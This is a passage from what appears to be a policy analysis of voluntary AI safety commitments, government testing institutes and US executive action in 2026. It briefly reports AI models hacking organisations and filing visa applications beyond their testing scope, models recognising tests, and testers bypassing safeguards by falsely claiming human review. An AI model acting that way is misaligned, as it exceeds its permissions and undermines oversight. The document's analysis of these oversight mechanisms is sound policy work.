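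Both organisations want tougher rules, and their criteria go well beyond what the companies promised at Seoul, so a low grade does not in itself mean that a company broke a promise. The missing thresholds for pausing are more serious, because the Seoul text did call for the companies to say when they would stop. A company could publish its document on time and still omit the thresholds that might later require it to give up a product.

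### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first framework of its kind, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company also made procedural promises, such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy and updating the text regularly. Lawmakers drew on frameworks like this one when they wrote the California and New York laws.

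On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. Under the old policy, the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version it responds more flexibly, without "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as a board member put it. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

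Critics regarded the change as a breach. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any AI company's safety promises. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic (2026) answered in its announcement that it had learned from more than two years with the policy, was keeping what had worked, and was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and rules for outside reviewers of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

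Anthropic is better seen as having broken its promise to pause, although it arguably kept to the policy's terms, since it had always said it would revise the policy and it announced the revision openly. A promise to pause is useful mainly because rivals and the public can count on it when pausing would put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic gave that disadvantage as its reason for withdrawing the promise. Its explanation is unusually direct evidence for the model in which a company stops cooperating once it expects its rivals to race ahead.

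The executive's argument is serious, though. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. That is a reason to want a rule that binds every developer at once, but little reason to rely on each company's own framework.

Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 20 months to May 2025, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five more in 2026, from 3.0 in February to 3.4 on 8 July. Few legislatures could amend a statute five times in under five months, but anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy must first find out which version applied at the time.

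Anthropic has publicly reported at least one result from the roadmap. In February, it set a goal of building an internal method for breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it early did not delay any product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October the company also said policies on releasing dangerous models might need to cover the pace of research as well, and that it plans to publish a framework on the pace of research by 15 January 2027.

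Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, a decision Dario Amodei announced in an essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause comes close to a counterexample to the theory, which would be a company holding back a valuable product with rivals close behind and no federal law in prospect.

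The pause doesn't show that voluntary promises bind, however, because Anthropic had withdrawn the relevant promise nine months earlier. It was a new decision, which the company can reverse at any time, and it concerns general release, whereas the old commitment also covered development. The pause may also have cost Anthropic less than it appears. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, at a time when the AI safety community, once its closest ally, was criticising it heavily. This was only the first day's reaction, and investors may have welcomed the caution or concluded that the unreleased model was very powerful.

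### An outside reviewer with no power to compel

The new risk reports have had one thorough review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published it on 20 October 2026, and it covered one section of Anthropic's report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

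METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only slightly because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

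METR's audit is better than most that voluntary schemes produce. Chemical companies in Responsible Care assessed themselves until 2005, whereas METR saw confidential material, disagreed with the company it was reviewing and published its reasons. The audit also answers one objection to the White House study, since a reviewer with inside access can check information that public documents leave out.

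However, the review depended on Anthropic's consent, and METR could not order any changes. Its finding is also worrying for any system that relies on a company's own reports. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve as fast, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal the change. An auditor with legal powers could require better methods before the next model, whereas METR can only say publicly that they are inadequate and hope that customers, investors or lawmakers care. Anthropic is probably the favourable case, since Mowshowitz (2026), writing a week later in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

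### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House tried to make outside auditing standard practice. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had hacked other organisations, including government agencies, during what should have been controlled tests.

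Mascellino sets out the four points:

1. Each company establishes internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
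3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. None of the four points requires the auditor's findings to be published, so the public could learn less from these audits than it did from METR's review.

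Trump called the accord that top tech firms signed on AI development "morally binding" and praised their "tremendous self-policing", but the accord has no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps. On the day of the signing, Trump also said that his government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", which leaves him little to bargain with. The accord still leaves room for a law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

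Several signatories were lukewarm. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each called the accord a start, and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, though it did sign the Dumfries House Principles that LaCasse reported in December. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the accord as a positive step in many ways that left questions unanswered.

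The accord had no dates for two months, until officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists five dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column of the table is a judgement about what an outsider could verify.

| Deadline | Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
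|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because an announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Hardly, unless the company publishes the standards |
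| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The dates make the accord more precise. After New Year, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the commitments are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee never meets could still claim to have kept its word.

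These five deadlines will test voluntary commitments better than the 2023 promises did, because they have exact dates and most of the steps are cheap. Companies will probably meet most of them. If a company missed a cheap one, that would be strong evidence against relying on the accord for anything expensive. Meeting the deadlines would be much weaker evidence in the accord's favour, since hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer almost nothing compared with delaying a model because of what the auditor found.

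### Agreeing on a ceiling

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a far more demanding commitment, in which the leading companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them in stages. To pass a limit, a company would first have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the next stage. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

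A shared limit needs a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a text has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute and works for any model that produces text, and a developer can calculate it before knowing what the model can do in practice.

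Anthropic replied within the week. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, co-founder Jared Kaplan released the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

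Developers first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks such as fixing software. The second stage can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company that reached a limit based on perplexity could therefore shift its computing power to reinforcement learning and make its model more capable without changing the official number, much as banks gamed the Basel capital formula.

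The exchange still improves on the earlier commitments, because two rivals have publicly discussed a measurable limit and one disclosed its own numbers without a legal duty to do so. It is too early to say more. The companies have exchanged a proposal and a reply but have not reached an agreement, and no one has said who would verify the figures or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

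### How a promise can acquire legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still end up in court, because some general laws apply to promises of every kind. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish companies that failed to comply with the accord, but he also said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside".

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive promises. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2012 Facebook settled the commission's charges that it had deceived users by breaking its privacy promises, and it accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The commission can't normally fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so an AI developer's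 first breach would probably bring an order and embarrassment, with large fines possible only after a second.

Vague wording protects companies here too, because a court is unlikely to find that a customer relied on a phrase like "robust internal controls". A company can also avoid most of the risk by publicly changing its policy before it changes its conduct, as Anthropic did in February. The accord's new deadlines would better support a deception case. Missing one would not be deceptive in itself, but a company that falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor would have made a false statement of fact.

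Investors in a public company have a separate remedy if it misleads them about safety. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, arguing that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm, as Duball reports from Reuters. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to argue later that the company hid the danger, but they don't help other people whom the models harm.

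A stranger harmed by an AI system would probably sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Companies' promises can help show what reasonable care was. If six leading companies have agreed that a developer needs an external auditor, a developer without one must explain why it thought the precaution unnecessary. An industry can't protect itself by promising little, either. In the 1932 US case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

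Negligence law has drawbacks for enforcing safety promises. Victims can sue only after the harm has occurred, and they must prove that the lapse caused it, which is difficult when a model has acted in ways its developer can't fully explain. Negligence law may also discourage companies from making detailed promises, because detailed safety procedures give a company's opponents more specific failures to allege than general statements do. California's SB 53 reduces this problem for large developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework.

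### The legal risk of promising together

Companies that do cooperate may get into trouble under antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

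The plaintiffs must show an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it isn't enough that competitors behaved alike or said similar things, since each may have reached the same view alone. Companies also have a right to ask the government for regulation, even if it would reduce competition. Speeches in favour of a slowdown are therefore a weak basis for a suit.

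A signed agreement to limit capabilities, as Altman and Brockman propose, would be much riskier. In 1978 an engineers' association that barred its members from bidding against one another on price told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Official encouragement may not help much either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved. An AI agreement differs from price-fixing in ways that a court might accept, especially if it sets a safety standard that any company can meet. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers will advise caution.

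A company faces no direct penalty for abandoning a joint safety promise, but it risks triple damages for keeping a joint promise to slow down. Companies can also use this risk as an excuse to avoid commitments they never wanted, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company that cites the risk is sincere.

Legislators could remove the problem by writing the limit into a statute, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. They could also pass the exemption that Amodei requested. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer reflects only the department's own intentions, so private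 plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue.

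## What AI safety institutes and government reviews achieve without legal powers

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed to it, and government testers mostly work on the same terms. The British and American AI safety institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model. But they have some advantages over a nonprofit like METR. Their staff can see classified information about weapons and hacking, and their colleagues elsewhere in government buy software, control exports and draft laws. Showing a model to a government tester also avoids the antitrust problem, because it involves no agreement with a competitor.

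### How a pre-release test works

A test begins with an agreement, usually a memorandum that records both sides' intentions but gives neither a right to sue. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that were to give it access to their major new models before and after release.

Developers can give testers different levels of access to a model. A tester with an ordinary account sees only what a customer would see. If the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testers therefore ask for versions with some or all of the safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given British and American testers several versions, from unprotected models to fully protected ones, along with prototypes of its safeguards and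 internal documents about them.

The testers then look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. They may ask the model expert questions in biology or test its hacking in a simulated computer network. In April 2026 the British institute published results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The simulation had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

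Time limits what testers can find. A test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, because testers with another week might find better instructions or tools for it. Rare failures are harder still. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance that testers see no misbehaviour in *n* tasks is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A company with millions of customers would see the failure within hours. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful, since Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often recognise a test.

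Better safeguards also take longer to test. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting forbidden biological information from the first, and more than seven hours for the second. They had found such a method for every system they had tested.

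After testing, the testers report to the company, usually in private, and the company decides whether to fix a problem, delay the model, add a warning or release the model unchanged. There is no pass mark, and the British institute has said since its foundation that it is not a regulator. The public may get a summary from the institute, a paragraph in the company's own account of the model, or nothing.

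### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The American figures in the table come mainly from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026.

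| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science and technology ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with no statute of its own |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| People | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No permanent director; the head of the parent institute fills in |
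| Published results | Reports on single models and a 2025 report on trends | Reports on Chinese models in 2025; Congress asked in August 2026 why publication had stopped |
| Models tested | More than 30 by December 2025 | Unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic; Chinese models after release |

The British and American institutes have the same legal powers, so their differences come from money, staff and political support. Britain spends eight times as much, although most of the leading developers are American. The US centre had three directors or acting directors in 2026. The Commerce Department hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Legal weakness alone therefore doesn't explain the American centre's troubles, and a statute without a budget would not fix them.

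OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may want this because a competent public tester finds flaws that its own staff missed and makes its products easier to trust. It may also prefer a federal body that can only advise over one that can punish. The request is consistent with both motives.

### What testing has changed

Companies have fixed problems that the institutes found. According to Anthropic, British and American testers attacked early versions of the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The testers got past one filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a general method of disguising harmful requests that was serious enough for Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of patching it.

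OpenAI gave a similar account in September 2025. The American testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had thought the weaknesses harmless, but fixed them within one business day of hearing about the attack. The Americans had learned how the system worked through early access, but they made this discovery after release. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to changes.

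These benefits are real, and no law was needed to get them. A voluntary scheme should be best at providing benefits of this kind, because a company has its own reasons to stop strangers from hijacking its product. Neither company described a release that it delayed or cancelled because of the testers' findings. The accounts come from the companies themselves, which had no duty to mention advice they rejected.

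### Late and refused access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before sharing it with the British institute, as the company later told *TIME*. Sixty British parliamentarians complained that summer that Google had broken its Seoul commitments. Google disputed this. The Seoul text did not oblige the company to use a government tester before every release, so there was no clear standard for judging the complaint.

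Chinese developers have mostly not offered their models for testing before release. The US centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, which it could do because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. Testers therefore get full access without the company's permission, but only after the public does.

A government can also obstruct testing by another country's institute. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute because it first wanted to make sure that American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that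 this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

About two weeks later the administration dropped the request. American developers could again give Britain early access without trouble from Washington, according to a *Telegraph* story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The British institute is the better funded and more productive of the two, yet it lost access to new models from two of the most important developers because of an American request that had no legal force. It had no legal right to the models, so the British government could only ask for access to be restored. If a British statute had required testing before a model went on sale, the companies would have had to weigh the American request against access to the British market. They might still have sided with Washington,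 which can offer or withhold far more.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, had only a consultative role, through the head of the centre's parent institute.

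The review has two stages. The agencies first develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on them. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides which models are above the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.

A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of hospitals, banks, power companies and the like. The general public gets the model later still. The order's text sets no minimum period for government access, so a company could offer two days and still have taken part.

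The order covers much less than the institutes' own tests. It deals with hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. It doesn't mention misalignment or specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked during the review would need another law to sue under.

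*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Cooley, describes participation as optional and finds that the order creates no new civil liability. It contrasts the classified threshold with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying AI systems.

### A rulebook that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Although only the tests and thresholds are classified, the White House did not publish the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. At the end of August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026,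 *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The document was still private on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest foreign intelligence services. These reasons apply much less to procedural rules, such as how a company applies, how long the government takes and who may see the model.

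Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made roughly this distinction in a letter to the president on 9 September. The 27 other signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

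Critics object that the public cannot judge a process that might "deny or restrict access" to powerful technology. They say smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage if only the largest companies know the rules, and that those companies may gain influence over the officials who review them. They also object that Congress is trying to write a law on frontier AI without seeing the government's scheme.

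The last objection matters most for the choice between soft law and statute, because legislators can't learn from a voluntary trial whose design and results they haven't seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal to strengthen the order, similarly objects to accepting AI systems on faith in institutions, without evidence others can verify.

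### Whether the review has become approval

Conner (2026) called the review a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal *Lawfare*. Others had doubted since July that the review was truly voluntary, including Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

The evidence for this view is mostly what the administration did to two companies. In June it placed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because officials feared that foreign adversaries would use it against American companies and infrastructure. It later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White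 House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The request about the British testers came in September, and Anthropic held its model back.

However, much of this happened before the framework was final. The cases show that the White House can delay or restrict a release, but they don't show that it uses the new review to do so. Export controls are also hard law, because Congress gave the executive power to restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, with criminal penalties for violations. The administration applied that power to an AI model. Section 3(c) doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what officials can derive from section 3, so a president who has promised not to license AI models under that section can still restrict them under other laws.

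Other facts count against the claim. The order's wording is unusually clear, and a company that received a formal refusal could quote the order in court. The administration withdrew its request about Britain within weeks. Trump also said in September that he would not limit the development of AI.

As the threat model predicts, an informal request can still control a release if the company expects refusing to hurt it more than complying. Anthropic had seen a product restricted in June, so it had good reason to expect that refusing in September would do it serious harm. OpenAI and any other developer that was watching could draw the same conclusion.

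"Approval in practice" therefore seems a fair description of how the White House treated the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though it is unproven as a description of the framework. One way to settle the question would be to find a developer that released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences, but outsiders can't look for one because they don't know which models are covered.

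If the description is right, companies have the burdens of a licence without its protections. A licensing statute normally sets out the criteria, gives the agency a deadline, requires reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal to a court. A developer that receives an informal request gets none of these protections and may not want to object in public. People who favour strict control of AI also have reason to be dissatisfied, because an official can drop a request as quietly as he made it, and no court or legislator would know that a dangerous model had gone through.

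### Changing institutions without legislation

Speed is the main argument for soft law. Officials designed a national review of frontier models in 60 days, while bills in Congress had been waiting for years. In 2023 both governments set up institutes within months of deciding to. When hacking became the most pressing danger in 2026, the White House could bring in the NSA at once. In the model of waiting, soft law cuts the time needed to amend a rule to nearly zero.

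A new government can reverse its predecessor's work just as easily. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers of the very largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule to implement the requirement but had not finished it when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day, which ended the reporting requirement.

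The American institute survived, but with a different purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain had made a milder change that February, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directing it towards crime and national security and away from bias. This followed a shift in the government's priorities rather than a change of government. Web pages change with the politics too. The American standards agency's page on AI dates from 2017 and is now titled "Super intelligence" (NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017)).

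Ministers can also move an institute's staff. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three senior officials from the American centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a small office will have more influence, and perhaps more money, if it is close to the president.

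The centre might have both more effect on decisions and less credibility outside government, and it has already all but stopped publishing its work. Customers, insurers and foreign regulators get little use from a tester whose findings they cannot read, however much officials value its advice.

An administration can go further and announce a duty where no statute clearly creates one. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. The White House then declared that all AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step,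 but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

Companies that want good relations with the White House will probably report incidents. The announcement is hard to classify because it is worded as a mandate but has only the legal effect of soft law. A company unsure whether an incident counts has no text to consult, and the next president could drop the policy without any formal step.

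### The international network

The institutes' international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States taking part. The network has no treaty and no power over its members or over companies. Teams from several countries have run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results agree. They found problems such as results that change with the language of the test or with small differences in how a team sets it up.

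In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The change probably made it easier for the American government to stay. This is a point in favour of informal arrangements, since a treaty organisation with safety in its founding text might have lost its most important member.

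The network can help governments agree on how to measure a model, but it can't give them access to one. Two of its leading members settled their dispute over British testing directly. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, most of the network's members could test models only after release, too late for their shared methods to affect it.

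### Proposals for a statutory footing

British ministers promised in 2024 to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and the institute more independent of government, but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed bills that would give the centre legal powers, and soon after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, policy groups called on Congress to codify it.

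At a minimum, a law could guarantee that an institute exists, with a budget and a director whom ministers can't easily remove. It could also give the institute a right to demand a model and its documentation. A stronger law could let the institute, or a regulator acting on its advice, block a release. The basic guarantee would have protected the American centre from much of its trouble in 2026, but the British institute would need a right of access to solve its main problem.

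Cybersecurity offers a precedent for voluntary guidance gaining legal force in stages. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how the American standards agency wrote a voluntary cybersecurity framework after a 2013 presidential order. In 2014 Congress confirmed the agency's role by statute but kept the framework voluntary. In 2016 officials rewrote the yearly audits of federal agencies to match it, and in 2017 another order made agencies use it, with their technology budgets at stake. Government contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that met recognised standards some legal protection against lawsuits over data breaches.

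Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that President Obama announced in 2012 and meant to turn into law. His administration published a draft bill in 2015. Industry called it excessive, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage over federal agencies and contractors, which it lacked over Facebook because it was not a customer.

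Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of AI and selling to it brings prestige. This is right for the terms on which companies sell to agencies, but less convincing for the decision to release a model publicly, since a company that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could give up a federal contract. Even in cybersecurity, Liu's successful case, the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. If frontier AI followed the same path, testing would become compulsory for models that the government buys and stay voluntary for the rest.

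Legal powers might also make companies less open with the institutes. Anthropic gave unprotected models and unfinished safeguards to testers who could not punish it for what they found. If a tester could block its product, a company would have reason to send lawyers to every meeting and provide only what the law required. An AI law could give the institute a right of access and give another agency the power to stop a release, similar to how the US nuclear industry and its regulator divide the work.

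## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

In September 2025 California became the first US state to pass a law on frontier AI safety, and the law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes the largest developers write, publish and follow a safety framework, and it lets the attorney general sue them if they don't. Like the British and American institutes, California officials can't demand a model for testing or block its release. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

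### Whom the California law covers

The first test is computing power. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by moving computation from initial training to these later stages. The text doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. A small model with many of the large one's abilities could therefore fall below the threshold.

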